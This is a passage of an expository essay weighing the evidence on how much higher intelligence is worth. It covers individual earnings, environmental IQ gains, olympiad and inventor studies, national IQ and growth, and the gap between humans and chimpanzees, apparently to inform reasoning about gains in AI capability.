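Suppose 900 people of ordinary ability earn 1 unit each and 100 people of higher ability earn 2. A lucky break then raises the earnings of a random 1% of each group to 10. That group of top earners has 9 people of ordinary ability and 1 of higher ability.

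| Earnings | Ordinary people | Able people | Share who are able |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 891 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 0 | 99 | 100% |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 10% |

Ability nearly doubles what a person can expect to earn. The able people earn (99 × 2 + 1 × 10)/100 = 2.08 on average, while the others earn (891 × 1 + 9 × 10)/900 = 1.09. Someone who looked only at the last column might miss this and conclude that ability stops paying above earnings of 2. The highest earners are mostly ordinary because there are nine times as many ordinary people who could get lucky.

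Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu showed in 2012 that the same thing can happen in less artificial models. According to Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners*, they simulated people with different levels of skill in repeated trials, where an early success made later successes more likely. Highly skilled people did well, but they were rare and had little room to benefit from luck. Moderately skilled people were common, and a few of them had long runs of luck that took them to the top. The most successful people were less skilled on average than those a little below them, much as in the Swedish data.

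Luck matters even more in *Talent vs Luck* (2018), a simulation in which random events multiply or shrink people's wealth. Over 10,000 runs, the richest person's talent averaged 0.667 on a scale from 0 to 1, only a little above the population's average. In a smaller set of 100 runs, the most talented winner scored 0.91 but ended up with only 6% as much wealth as the richest winner. The programmers chose how much luck mattered, so the simulation isn't evidence about real economies, but it shows that moderately able people can fill the top places even when more ability still helps people get rich.

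*IQ & Income* objects that if IQs above 115 raised earnings a lot, we would expect them to pull up the average IQ of top earners, so a plateau in that average should still count as some evidence of diminishing returns. That is reasonable when high earnings come mainly from skill, but less so when they depend heavily on luck, inheritance or connections. Keuschnigg and colleagues argue that family resources and lucky breaks decide who gets the best-paid jobs, so by their own explanation, their curve is weaker evidence of what ability is worth.

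When Terviö grouped the Finnish men by ability, their average rank in earnings rose almost in a straight line from the 15th to the 90th percentile of test scores and slightly faster above that. The increase at the top was clearer in euros than in ranks, because the highest earners make so much more than everyone else. Bratsberg and colleagues also report that earnings rise fastest at the top of the ability range in both countries. The best available evidence therefore suggests that the financial returns to the individual from higher ability are constant or somewhat increasing up to an IQ of around 135.

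Ability might not cause all of this. The Finnish men also took a test of traits such as self-confidence and motivation to lead, and their scores on it correlated at 0.41 with their cognitive scores. Pay also rises with those traits, along a curve of nearly the same shape. Fortune (2023) notes that the Swedish study did not account for such traits either. It also points out that very able people sometimes choose interesting work, such as academia, over well-paid work. In those cases, pay may understate what their ability is worth to them.

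### When people become more able

Adding compute changes a system's ability, whereas most earnings studies compare people who were different to begin with. Children with high scores may also have richer parents or better schools, so raising another child's score might not bring the same benefits. The closest human equivalent to adding compute is a change that makes people more able than they would otherwise have been.

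Iodine is probably the most dramatic case. A developing brain needs it, and in the early twentieth century many Americans got too little from their food. Salt producers began adding iodine in 1924. Feyrer, Politi and Weil (2017), in *The Cognitive Effects of Micronutrient Deficiency*, compared men born just before and after this change in places with low and high natural iodine. They estimated that iodised salt raised IQ by about 15 points in the most deficient quarter of the population, or nearly 4 points averaged across the whole country.

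The economists inferred these gains from where the army placed recruits during the Second World War, since it was more likely to send those with high test scores to its air forces. Their method can't distinguish a rise in g from a rise in the particular skills the army tested.

Earnings offer another check, because few employers pay for skill at taking tests. In *When It Rains It Pours*, Adhvaryu, Bednar and colleagues (2020) estimated that access to iodised salt before birth raised later incomes by 11%, mainly through changes in young women's working lives. Iodine deficiency also harms physical health, so some of that gain may not come from higher intelligence.

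Lead lowers IQ, and removing it prevents a loss. Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues (2005), in *Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children's Intellectual Function*, combined data on 1,333 children from seven long-term studies. A rise in blood lead from 2.4 to 10 micrograms per decilitre was associated with a loss of about 4 IQ points, the next 10 micrograms with a loss of about 2, and the 10 after that with about 1. The researchers adjusted for factors such as the mother's IQ and the quality of the home, but they did not run an experiment. The loss is not confined to one skill, because full-scale IQ combines many kinds of task, but a lower full-scale score does not by itself show that lead lowers g.

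Governments have put a price on these points. At 2% of earnings per point, sparing a child a 4-point loss is worth about 8% of lifetime pay. But economists get the 2% by comparing people whose scores differ for many reasons, and then assume that a point saved by removing lead is worth the same as any other. *Monetary Valuation of Children's Cognitive Outcomes in Economic Evaluations* also reports that much of the value comes through education. In one estimate from the 1990s, 72% of the gain in earnings arose because children with higher scores went further in school. In *The effect of early cognitive ability on earnings over the life-cycle*, Falch and Sandgren (2008) likewise found that most of the return to ability at age ten comes through education. A child who gained the points but could not stay in school longer would probably see a much smaller rise in earnings.

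Studies of iodine deficiency and lead poisoning also provide little evidence about what extra intelligence is worth at the upper end of the range. Both conditions keep people below the ability they would otherwise reach. Correcting them can be very valuable even if another 15 IQ points would do little for someone who already has an IQ of 130.

Extra schooling can raise the scores of healthy children too. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, combined 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people and found that an additional year of education adds between 1 and 5 IQ points, depending on the method used to estimate it. Studies that adjusted for people's earlier scores found about 1 point, and studies of laws that forced pupils to stay in school longer found about 2. Studies that compared children just old enough to start school with those who had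 to wait a year found about 5. The estimate of 2 points is probably the most useful here, because a change in the law affects pupils whether or not they are good at school.

These gains may not reach g. In *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability, or in Specific Skills?*, Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015) studied 1,091 Scots who took an intelligence test at 11 and ten more tests at about 70. If schooling had raised g, people with more schooling should have done better on all ten tests, in proportion to how strongly each test depends on g. The data fitted better if education had improved some particular skills directly. Those skills can still be valuable, so a developer can't use the returns to schooling alone to estimate what a more general mind is worth.

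The largest change, which nobody planned, was the rise in average test scores in many countries during the twentieth century, by roughly 3 IQ points per decade. This trend is called the Flynn effect, after the political scientist James Flynn. In Terviö's Finnish data, the average band rose from 5.05 among men born in 1962 to 5.87 among those born about 13 years later, equivalent to about 6 IQ points. The army then redrew its bands and the average fell to 5.17, even though the men's raw scores were still rising.

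Bratsberg and Røgeberg (2019), in *Norwegian IQ scores are falling*, found that scores in Norway rose for several decades and then began to fall among men born after 1975. Both changes also appear between brothers with the same parents, so they must come from changes in the men's surroundings rather than their genes. Better nutrition, smaller families, longer schooling and more practice with abstract puzzles could all have contributed to the rise.

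If the rise in scores were a rise in g, scores should have risen most on the tests that depend most on g. *Is the Flynn Effect on g?* (te Nijenhuis and van der Flier, 2013) combined earlier studies and found a modest negative correlation (−0.38) between a test's dependence on g and its gains. The gains could still have value, because people may have become much better at some kinds of abstract reasoning that modern jobs reward, while the common factor behind their scores changed far less than the scores did.

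## What exceptional ability is worth to everyone else

Earnings measure what ability is worth to the person who has it. Its worth to everyone combined can be much smaller if that person wins contests, or much larger if they make discoveries.

### Contests and discoveries

A contest rewards people for beating their rivals, however narrowly. Suppose Anna and Ben apply for a job that pays $100,000, and the loser will take one that pays $60,000. Ben is slightly more able and would get the better job. If a few extra IQ points put Anna ahead, she earns $40,000 more and Ben earns $40,000 less. Everyone else gains only if she does the job better than he would have. If she produces $3,000 a year more than he would have, her raise is more than 13 times the social value of those points. If Anna and Ben had both gained the same number of points, Ben would still have got the job, and the only benefit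 would be better work.

Pay for discoveries tends to be too low because many people who benefit never pay the discoverer. Suppose a chemist finds a cheaper way to make an antibiotic, which saves $20 million a year. Her employer collects $4 million of this in licence fees, hospitals keep the other $16 million, and she gets a single bonus of $100,000, or 0.5% of the first year's savings.

A discoverer can also get too much credit. If another team would have found the same process three years later, the chemist's ability was worth only the savings from those three years, or $60 million.

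Equally able people go into both kinds of work. *Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) lists the careers of Americans who by age 13 had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 in mathematical or verbal reasoning. One holds 43 patents, and another is a professional poker player who wins more than $100,000 a year from other players.

Nobody can directly measure what one person's ability is worth to everyone else, so researchers mostly count publications, citations, patents and prizes, which are more closely tied to discovery than pay is.

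### Ability and discovery

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly competition for school pupils. More than 100 countries send teams of up to six, and each pupil works alone on six problems worth seven points each. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) followed all 4,710 people who took part between 1981 and 2000 and counted the mathematical papers they had published by 2015.

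Agarwal and Gaule found that each extra point out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad was associated with 2.6% more publications and 4.5% more citations. The differences compound, so a participant who scored 30 could expect about 43% more publications and 85% more citations than one with the average score of 16. These percentages are approximate because many participants published nothing and the economists added one to every count before taking logarithms. Points on the two hardest problems predicted later success better than points on the other four.

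The gap was widest for the rarest achievements. Gold medallists with a doctorate in mathematics were 50 times as likely as people with doctorates from the world's top ten departments to win a Fields Medal, the most prestigious award in mathematics. However, only about 0.2% of the olympiad participants won one, so this figure depends on very few people.

A later study, *Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2025), also covers the olympiads in physics, chemistry, informatics and biology. It reports that about 1,000 pupils a year win medals in these competitions, and that medallists go on to win 10% of the most prestigious science prizes, 20 times the rate for graduates of top universities. About 3% of gold medallists in mathematics win a major prize.

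Mathematical ability seems to be an unusually good predictor of success. In an earlier version of the study, which found fewer prizewinners overall, Agarwal and colleagues found that people from the mathematical olympiad had won 11 prizes outside mathematics. People from the physics olympiad had won 9 prizes across all fields, and people from the biology olympiad had won none. Mathematical problems may be a better test of general problem-solving. The mathematical olympiad may also attract more of the ablest pupils, because it is older and needs only pen and paper.

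The military tests in the Nordic countries can't distinguish a man with an IQ of 140 from one with an IQ of 160, but an American study used a test that can. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth began in 1971 and covers more than 5,000 people, according to *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*. Most of them took the SAT, a university entrance exam, at about 13, several years before the usual age. Very few children that young get close to full marks, so the exam can distinguish exceptional children from very good ones.

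Lubinski and Benbow, who run the study, divided more than 2,300 participants from the top 1% into four groups by score. More than 25 years later, people in the highest group were more likely than those in the lowest to have achievements such as a doctorate, a patent or a scientific publication. Similar differences appeared among people who had the same level of education and had attended universities of similar quality.

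They also describe 320 participants from the top 1 in 10,000, whose estimated IQs are around 160 or higher, and 259 people from a similar programme at Duke University. In the first group, 44% earned doctorates and 15% held patents. In the Duke group, 37% earned doctorates and 9% held patents. In the general population, under 2% have doctorates and 1% hold patents. Both groups had also achieved more in their work than typical members of the top 1%. More ability therefore still seems to help with discovery well above the levels covered by the earnings data.

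Data from Finland cover most of the men in a country, rather than unusual groups such as Olympiad medallists and precocious children. In *The Social Origins of Inventors*, Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues (2017) matched European patent records with military test scores for about 350,000 men, of whom 4,754 were inventors. They used the part of the test in which men complete visual patterns, because schooling seems to affect it least. Men with the very highest scores were five to six times as likely to invent as men with scores in the middle. The top 5% of scorers included 19% of the inventors, so about 5% of these high scorers were inventors, compared with 1.3% of all the men.

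A man's chance of becoming an inventor rises more and more steeply with his IQ percentile, but percentiles exaggerate the steepening because they are further apart in IQ near the top. On a bell curve, going from the 50th to the 55th percentile takes about 2 IQ points, while going from the 94th to the 99th takes about 12.

The curve still steepens if we use IQ points. After adjusting for family background, Aghion and colleagues found that men who scored in the 91st to 95th percentiles were 2.4 percentage points more likely to invent than men who scored a little below average, and the top 5% were 3.5 percentage points more likely. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average IQ is about 94 in the below-average group, 122 in the 91st to 95th percentiles, and 131 in the top 5%. The chance of inventing therefore rises by about 0.09 percentage points per IQ point between 94 and 122, and by about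 0.12 between 122 and 131.

Ability matters less for entry to some well-paid professions than for inventing. If every man had scored in the top tenth, the Finnish model predicts 183% more inventors, 86% more doctors and no more lawyers, according to VoxEU's *The social origins and IQ of inventors*. If every man's father had been in the top tenth of earners, it predicts only about 30% more inventors, but 72% more doctors and 78% more lawyers. Universities limit places in medicine and law, so these figures are not forecasts, but they suggest that family advantages help most in careers where people compete for a fixed number of places.

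### Credit and contribution

Counts of prizes and patents show who makes discoveries, but not how many discoveries the world would lack without those people. Committees award roughly the same number of science prizes each year, so if every olympiad medallist had worked outside science, other scientists would have won their prizes. The loss to everyone else would depend on whether the remaining scientists made the same discoveries, and how much later.

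Able people can also take jobs that others would have held. After the Soviet Union collapsed, many of its best mathematicians moved to the United States. Agarwal and Gaule cite work by George Borjas and Kirk Doran, who found that the newcomers displaced some American mathematicians. Counting the newcomers' papers would therefore overstate what they added to American mathematics.

On the other hand, able scientists make their colleagues more productive. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) studied 112 eminent scientists who died unexpectedly early. After the deaths, their co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. A count of the eminent scientists' own papers would leave out this contribution.

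Agarwal and Gaule argue that displacement mainly affects who gets the posts, and that knowledge advances faster when the most talented people have them. This is true if the most talented are much better than the people they displace. The Fields Medal figures suggest they are, but a medal goes to whoever is best, even if the runner-up is almost as good. Citations are somewhat better evidence because two papers can both be highly cited, but they don't show how long the world would have waited for the same result.

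### Ability, interest and access

High scorers may also succeed for reasons other than ability. For instance, an olympiad medal could make a pupil more confident or help her get into a better university. Agarwal and Gaule tested this by comparing pupils just above and just below the medal cut-offs. In 2000, for example, a pupil with 30 points won gold and a pupil with 29 won silver, although their abilities were probably almost the same. If medals themselves caused success, the pupils just above a cut-off should have done clearly better later.

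Pupils just above a cut-off were not clearly more likely to earn a doctorate in mathematics than those just below it. The estimated difference was 1.4 percentage points in their favour, but the margin of error runs from about 3.5 points less likely to 6.3 points more likely, so a large effect is unlikely and a modest one is possible. The comparison also can't separate natural ability from years of practice, since both raise a pupil's score. Agarwal and Gaule use "talent" to mean the combination.

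Participants from poorer countries tended to produce less research. Those from low-income countries produced about 29% fewer publications and received about 43% fewer citations than participants from rich countries with the same score (differences of 0.34 and 0.56 in logarithms). They were also about half as likely to earn a doctorate from a top department. If participants from all the poorer countries had published at the same rate as those from rich countries, the whole group's output would have been about 10% higher.

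Weak universities and lack of money are plausible causes, but Agarwal and Gaule could not rule out others. Pupils in poor countries may train harder for the olympiad because it can get them into a good university, in which case the same score would indicate less ability. They may also care less about mathematics for its own sake, or prefer careers that pay sooner. Agarwal and Gaule found no sign that medallists from low-income countries had moved into other academic fields.

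The comparison also leaves out everyone who never reached an olympiad. About nine in ten of the world's young people live in developing countries, but most winners of the Nobel science prizes were born in the United States, Europe or Japan, according to F&D (2025), the International Monetary Fund's magazine. Selection by tests has limits in rich countries too. Dona Matthews, a developmental psychologist quoted in Nature (2016), worries that programmes built around predicting who will rise to the top neglect the many children tests miss.

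Better access helps only the pupils who use it. Agarwal and Gaule (*Developing Math Talent Worldwide*, 2026) ran an experiment with 620 highly able pupils from 44 countries. They offered a randomly chosen group a free 18-week online course in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, and gave the others an equivalent textbook and study plan. The offer raised exam results by 0.16 standard deviations on average. For pupils who took part fully, the estimated gain was 0.66 standard deviations.

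But only 15% took part fully in the course, and about half of those with a place hardly took part at all, even though the top third in the exam won $500 each. The pupils' background and earlier results explained only about 10% of the differences in participation. Test scores evidently do not capture persistence well, and discovery usually takes years of persistence. The course also helped pupils more in capital cities and in countries with strong training traditions, so ability, persistence and good local teaching each seem to be worth more when the others are present. Calaway likewise finds that mathematics teachers who organise clubs and competitions cause exceptional pupils to win more honours and to choose scientific subjects.

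Interests and particular strengths affect what able people discover. In the American study, 563 participants also took tests of spatial ability, which includes imagining how shapes fit together. By age 48, those with patents tended to be stronger in spatial than in verbal ability, while those who had published in the humanities or social sciences tended to be stronger in verbal ability. Lubinski and Benbow report that mathematical and verbal scores explained 10.5% of the variation in the kind of creative work people did, and that adding spatial scores raised this to 18%. They also find that people's interests provide information that the ability tests do not.

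The Finnish data are the best evidence on family background. Sons of the richest fathers were about ten times as likely to invent as sons of the poorest. But richer parents are also more educated and have sons with higher test scores. When Aghion and colleagues adjusted for both, the effect of having a father in the top 5% of earners fell by two-thirds, and scoring in the top 5% on the test had almost five times that remaining effect. Ability also predicted invention among brothers close in age, so differences between families can't explain the whole link between ability and invention.

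The share of the credit that goes to ability depends on what else the model includes. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The social origins of inventors* (2017), IQ accounts for 66% of the variation that the model explains, and parents' education for 16%. An earlier draft, *Living the American Dream in Finland* (2016), by Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, included the inventors' own education, which accounted for 81.7%, while IQ accounted for 16.8%. The two results are compatible because able people stay in education longer, so when the model includes education, some of the effect that ability has through education is counted as education's.

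A father's income makes more difference to a boy's chance of becoming an inventor when the boy is very able. VoxEU reports that having a father in the top 5% of earners instead of the poorest fifth would raise that chance more than three times as much for a boy with an ability score in the top 5% as for a boy with an average score.

Parents' education itself seems to affect whether a child becomes an inventor. Finland opened several new universities in the twentieth century, and people who grew up near one were more likely to take a degree. *Parental Education and Invention* (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2023) used this to compare otherwise similar families among 1.45 million Finns. It estimates that having a parent with a master's degree raises a child's chance of becoming an inventor by about 3 percentage points, when the average chance is 0.7%. The effect became weaker after Finland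 introduced comprehensive schools in the 1970s, which suggests that good schools can partly make up for having less educated parents.

Ability therefore probably causes more discovery, but the size of the effect depends on schooling, persistence and opportunity. Estimates from rich countries and elite competitions measure the effect when most of these are already in place.

### The ability of nations

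If able people benefit those around them, a country should gain more from a rise in everyone's ability than a person gains from a rise in their own. The economist Garett Jones makes this claim in *Hive Mind: How Your Nation's IQ Matters So Much More Than Your Own*. He says countries' average test scores are strongly linked to their income per person, much as people's IQs as teenagers are linked to their IQs in middle age.

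A strong correlation across countries is not enough to support the claim, because it can arise even if nobody gains from other people's ability. Suppose each IQ point adds $600 to a worker's own pay and nothing to anyone else's, and luck adds or subtracts an amount with a standard deviation of $40,000. Within a country, the correlation between IQ and pay is only 0.22. But good and bad luck cancel out across millions of workers, so if countries differ only in average IQ, the correlation between their average IQ and average pay is almost exactly 1.

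We therefore have to compare how much income rises with each IQ point. Jones and the psychologist Joel Schneider did this in *IQ in the Production Function* (2010), using immigrants to the United States. Immigrants earned about 1% more for each point in their home country's average IQ, which is similar to what many studies of individuals find. At that rate, differences in average IQ would explain only about a sixth of income inequality between countries. Countries' scores and incomes are much more closely related than that, so Jones and Schneider concluded that ability matters more for groups than for individuals.

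In an earlier paper (2006), they ran 1,330 statistical models with different combinations of other possible causes of economic growth, and found that one extra point of average IQ went with about 0.11 percentage points more growth per year.

The education economists Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann used school tests instead of IQ. In *Do Better Schools Lead to More Growth?* (2012), they put international mathematics and science tests from 1964 to 2003 on a common scale and compared 50 countries' scores with their economic growth from 1960 to 2000. After adjusting for each country's income in 1960 and average years of schooling, they found that countries whose pupils scored one standard deviation higher grew about 2 percentage points faster per year. Jones and Schneider's rate implies a similar figure, about 1.7 points for one standard deviation of IQ.

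These effects are very large. If two countries start with the same income and one grows at 4% a year and the other at 2%, the first is about 2.2 times as rich after 40 years. For an individual, if each IQ point is worth 2% of pay, 15 points are worth about 35% of pay.

Jones suggests several reasons why a country might gain more from higher scores than individual workers do. People with higher scores tend to save more, which gives everyone more capital to work with. They also cooperate more and are more likely to support policies that help markets work. Some valuable products require many people to avoid mistakes, so each worker's care is worth more when colleagues are careful too.

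But the data on national IQ are poor. Jones and Schneider used a collection by Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen, which put the average for sub-Saharan Africa below 70. Wicherts, Dolan and van der Maas (2010) reviewed the published results using explicit rules about which studies to include, and found an average of about 82 on most kinds of test. At 0.11 percentage points of growth per IQ point, that difference changes predicted growth by 1.3 percentage points a year. When Jones argues that IQ tests roughly measure general intelligence, he relies on studies from rich countries whose subjects were reasonably healthy and had some prospect of a real education. In poor countries, low scores may mainly reflect illness, hunger or bad schools, which also hold back growth directly.

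School test scores are better data because they come from larger and more representative samples. Reverse causation is still a problem, because countries that grow can afford better food, health care and schools, all of which raise scores. Hanushek and Woessmann also use many scores from late in the period whose growth they are trying to explain. When Komatsu and Rappleye (2017) compared scores with growth in later years, they found a much weaker link.

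Hanushek and Woessmann have two main replies. First, they report that scores from before the mid-1980s predict growth in the following years, and that later growth can't have caused the earlier scores. Second, they found that among immigrants to the United States, the home country's scores predict earnings for people who went to school there, but not for people from the same country who went to school in America. The second finding is good evidence that what pupils learn raises their productivity. But it concerns the immigrants' own pay, so it can't show that anyone else gains from their skills.

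The benefits to others are therefore the least certain part of the national estimates. A convincing test would need a country whose average ability rose for reasons unrelated to its economy. The introduction of iodised salt in the United States comes close. It raised the average American IQ by nearly 4 points, which would add about 0.4 percentage points to yearly growth at Jones and Schneider's rate. But the first people to benefit started work around the Second World War, when so much else was changing that an effect of that size would be very hard to detect.

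## What the difference between humans and other apes shows

People differ much less from one another in ability than they do from chimpanzees. The two lineages separated roughly six or seven million years ago. A few hundred thousand chimpanzees now survive in African forests, while more than eight billion people live almost everywhere on Earth and a few have walked on the Moon. The third premise of the argument from humans is that this gap shows how much a large increase in general intelligence is worth.

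### Yudkowsky's argument from evolution

Yudkowsky makes the most detailed case for the premise, based on the fact that humans have achieved far more than chimpanzees although human brains are only about four times as large.

He warns against treating this as a law of brain size, because he thinks most of the difference lies in how the two brains process information. The size of an organ can change quickly under strong selection, so if an ape brain only had to grow fourfold to become a human one, our ancestors would probably have got there much sooner. In a summary on LessWrong, Yudkowsky adds that the growth of the brain is evidence that larger brains brought increasing returns in fitness (success at leaving descendants), not direct evidence of how intelligence scales with size.

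Yudkowsky's reasoning starts from the brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's total. If an extra calorie did more good in the immune system than in the brain, individuals with slightly smaller brains and stronger immune systems would leave more descendants. The brain would shrink until an extra calorie did equal good in either. A mutation might then let the brain do the same work on 19% of the body's energy. If more thinking brought little benefit, selection would favour a smaller brain that used less energy for the same work. But our ancestors evolved larger brains. Yudkowsky infers that improvements in how the brain worked made additional brain tissue more valuable. Similarly, a household that buys efficient light bulbs may end up spending more on lighting, because it is now worth lighting the garden too.

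However, brains could also have grown because they became easier to feed. *Molecular Insights into Human Brain Evolution* reports the view that they could expand only once diets had improved. Suppose successive additions to the brain bring 10, 8, 6 and 4 units of fitness, and the need to feed each one takes away 7. Only the first two are worthwhile. If cooking reduces that loss to 5, the third becomes worthwhile and the brain grows, although each addition still brings less than the one before. Growth therefore shows that the added fitness exceeded the loss from feeding a larger brain, but not that returns were rising.

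Yudkowsky also argues from the timing of human evolution. He counts 3.2 million years from *Australopithecus*, a small-brained relative that walked upright, to *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million years from *Homo erectus* to modern humans. Over that time, brain size grew at a steady or somewhat increasing pace. If each improvement had been much harder than the last, later ones should have come more slowly. He grants that selection for intelligence probably intensified as our ancestors competed more with their brains, so constant returns could explain the apparent acceleration.

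Population genetics limits how far the returns could have fallen. If a mutation raises fitness by a fraction s, it has a chance of about 2s of spreading through the whole population, which takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations in a population of N. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading and takes about 875 generations. With a 0.3% advantage, the chance is 0.6% and the time is about 8,750 generations, or more than 200,000 years. Mutations with such small benefits could hardly have driven rapid evolution.

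But the benefit of each mutation could have fallen from 10% to 3% without stopping evolution. Fitness can also depend on beating rivals, as getting a job does. Yudkowsky accepts that if people choose mates who seem even slightly cleverer than the others, a small gain in ability can bring many more descendants. The same gain would help much less with solving a scientific problem, where being slightly better than someone else brings no extra benefit.

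### Brain size and neurons

Volume is a crude measure of a brain, because neurons are more tightly packed in some species than in others. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel helped develop a way to estimate the number of neurons by dissolving brain tissue and counting the cell nuclei in samples of the liquid. *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* gives estimates of 86 billion neurons for humans, 33 billion for gorillas and 28 billion for chimpanzees. Humans therefore have about three times as many neurons as chimpanzees, compared with about four times the brain volume.

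In other respects the human brain is an ordinary primate brain. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, a study from Herculano-Houzel's group, reports that it has the mass expected of a primate brain with that many neurons, and that the expected share of those neurons is in the cerebral cortex, the outer layer involved in perception, planning and language.

Primates do have an advantage over most other mammals, whose neurons get larger as their brains do. According to Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, when brain mass doubles from one primate species to another, the number of neurons roughly doubles too. In rodents, the same doubling in brain mass increases the number of neurons by only about 60%. A rodent with as many neurons as a human would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms.

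This makes the human brain look like a larger version of an ape's, which seems to conflict with Yudkowsky's view that the two differ mostly in how they work. He answers that evolution builds complex new organs slowly, because many mutations are useful only after earlier ones have spread. A few hundred thousand generations would therefore leave the overall anatomy much the same, even if many small changes improved how the brain works. Neuron counts can't settle this, since two brains with the same number of neurons may learn in different ways.

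The number of neurons also doesn't fully explain ability across species. In *The elephant brain in numbers* (2014), Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human number. But 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, a region that helps control movement. The elephant's cortex has only 5.6 billion neurons, compared with about 16 billion in the human cortex.

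Another measure compares an animal's brain with the size expected for its body. Human brains are 7.5 times the expected size, bottlenose dolphin brains are 5.3 times, and ox brains are half. However, *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* points out that this measure fails to explain how capuchin monkeys compare with gorillas. Capuchins have larger brains for their bodies but are not more capable. Humans come first on several measures, but because no other species can do things like build rockets, researchers can't easily tell which of those measures matters.

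Researchers have many more cases to study when they compare humans with each other. Deary and colleagues report correlations of 0.24 to 0.39 between brain volume and test scores in combined studies, and the highest figure came from studies with better tests. In 18,426 people from the British health study, the correlation was 0.276, so brain volume accounted for about 8% of the variation in scores. In *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022) combined 194 samples with more than 26,000 people and also found that people with larger brains tend to score higher. Part of the link may come from childhood nutrition, which affects both brain size and scores.

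At a correlation of 0.276 between brain volume and IQ, people whose brains are one standard deviation larger than average score about 4 IQ points higher. This lets us check whether size alone could explain the gap with chimpanzees. A standard deviation in human brain volume is roughly a tenth of the average, so a brain a quarter of the human size is about 7.5 standard deviations below average. If the human relationship continued that far, someone with that brain would score about 31 points below average, an IQ of 69. People with an IQ of 69 can talk and learn a trade, which no chimpanzee can do. Either the relationship gets much steeper below the human range, or something other than size makes most of the difference.

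Neuron counts vary widely among people too. *The uniqueness of the human brain* describes three studies of the cortex in which some people had at least twice as many neurons as others. One study found counts from 10 billion to 25 billion. People at both ends of that range have language and can learn to read.

### Cumulative culture

One explanation for human success is that each of us is much cleverer than an ape. The main rival explanation is cumulative culture, which means that people keep discoveries and add to them. A chimpanzee that discovers a better way to crack nuts may pass it to a few others, but most of what it learned is lost when it dies.

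In 2007 the psychologist Esther Herrmann and her colleagues compared 105 children aged about two and a half with 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans on physical and social tasks. The physical tasks included tracking a hidden reward, choosing the larger of two amounts and using a stick to reach something. In the social tasks, the children and apes had to copy a solution they had just seen, follow someone's gaze or understand a gesture.

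| | Correct on physical tasks | Correct on social tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Children | About 68% | About 74% |
| Chimpanzees | About 68% | About 36% |
| Orangutans | About 59% | About 33% |

The children's brains were already more than twice the size of a chimpanzee's, yet they did no better than chimpanzees on the physical tasks. They did better at learning from others and communicating with them. Herrmann and her colleagues concluded that humans have specialised social skills that let children acquire their culture's knowledge, not just more general intelligence.

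The experiment probably overstates the difference in social skills, because human researchers ran the tests and the apes had to learn from another species. It is also weak evidence about human adults. They can reason about levers and orbits in ways no ape can, and schooling and later brain growth could both contribute to that.

Small differences in how accurately a species copies skills can have large effects. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill passes through about 10 learners before someone gets it wrong. At 95% it passes through about 20, and at 99% about 100. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a forum post about how quickly AI might improve, uses the 90% and 95% figures to argue that culture may become useful quite abruptly as a species gets better at learning.

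Even very intelligent people often fail without the right culture. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes European explorers who starved in places where local people lived well. Robert Burke and William Wills died in the Australian interior in 1861, although they were eating nardoo, a fern that local people relied on. Nardoo is harmful unless prepared properly, and the explorers had not learned all the steps.

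Henrich also argues that large, well-connected populations produce better technology. In a model he published in 2004, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the population. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few are better by luck or insight. The average skill changes in each generation by:

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Here α is how far a typical copy falls short, β is how much the copies vary, and N is the number of people who learn from one another. If α is 8 times β, skill improves only when N is above about 1,700. In a group of 1,000, lucky improvements are too rare to make up for the errors, so the skill slowly decays. A harder skill, with α at 9 times β, improves only when N is above about 4,600.

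Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago. By the time Europeans arrived, its few thousand inhabitants had a much simpler set of tools than people on the mainland. Archaeologists have found that earlier Tasmanians made bone tools and ate fish, while later ones did not. Nobody thinks they had become less intelligent. Critics reply that Tasmanians may have given up fishing because other food was better worth the effort.

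Evidence from the Pacific gives the theory some support. In 2010 the anthropologists Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd counted the kinds of tool that ten island societies used to get food from the sea. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. But population was only loosely related to the number of tools. Yap had fewer people than the Trobriand Islands but had 43 kinds of tool, compared with 19. Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued in 2016 that the pattern does not hold among hunter-gatherers, whose tools depend more on the environment.

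History provides better evidence that culture matters. Human brains reached roughly their present size at least 200,000 years ago, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago and writing about 5,000 years ago. Genes kept changing too, and Yudkowsky cites a claim that the rate of genetic change rose a hundredfold after farming began, though much of that change may have affected traits like milk digestion. New mutations can't explain recent progress, because even one that gives a 3% advantage takes hundreds of generations to spread, and the first practical steam engines were built only about 12 generations ago.

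The size of the gap between humans and chimpanzees therefore depends on when we measure it. People 100,000 years ago had brains about as large as ours, but they lived in small bands and hunted with simple weapons. They already had an advantage over chimpanzees, though most of the difference we see today appeared later, without a matching increase in brain size.

### Dividing the credit

A better culture would not necessarily have let chimpanzees do the same. Yudkowsky argues that even if chimpanzees could transfer skills directly from brain to brain, they would probably never understand linear algebra. Intelligence and culture are complements, meaning each is worth more when the other is present.

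A made-up example shows why we can't simply divide the credit between them:

| | No accumulated knowledge | Accumulated knowledge |
|---|---|---|
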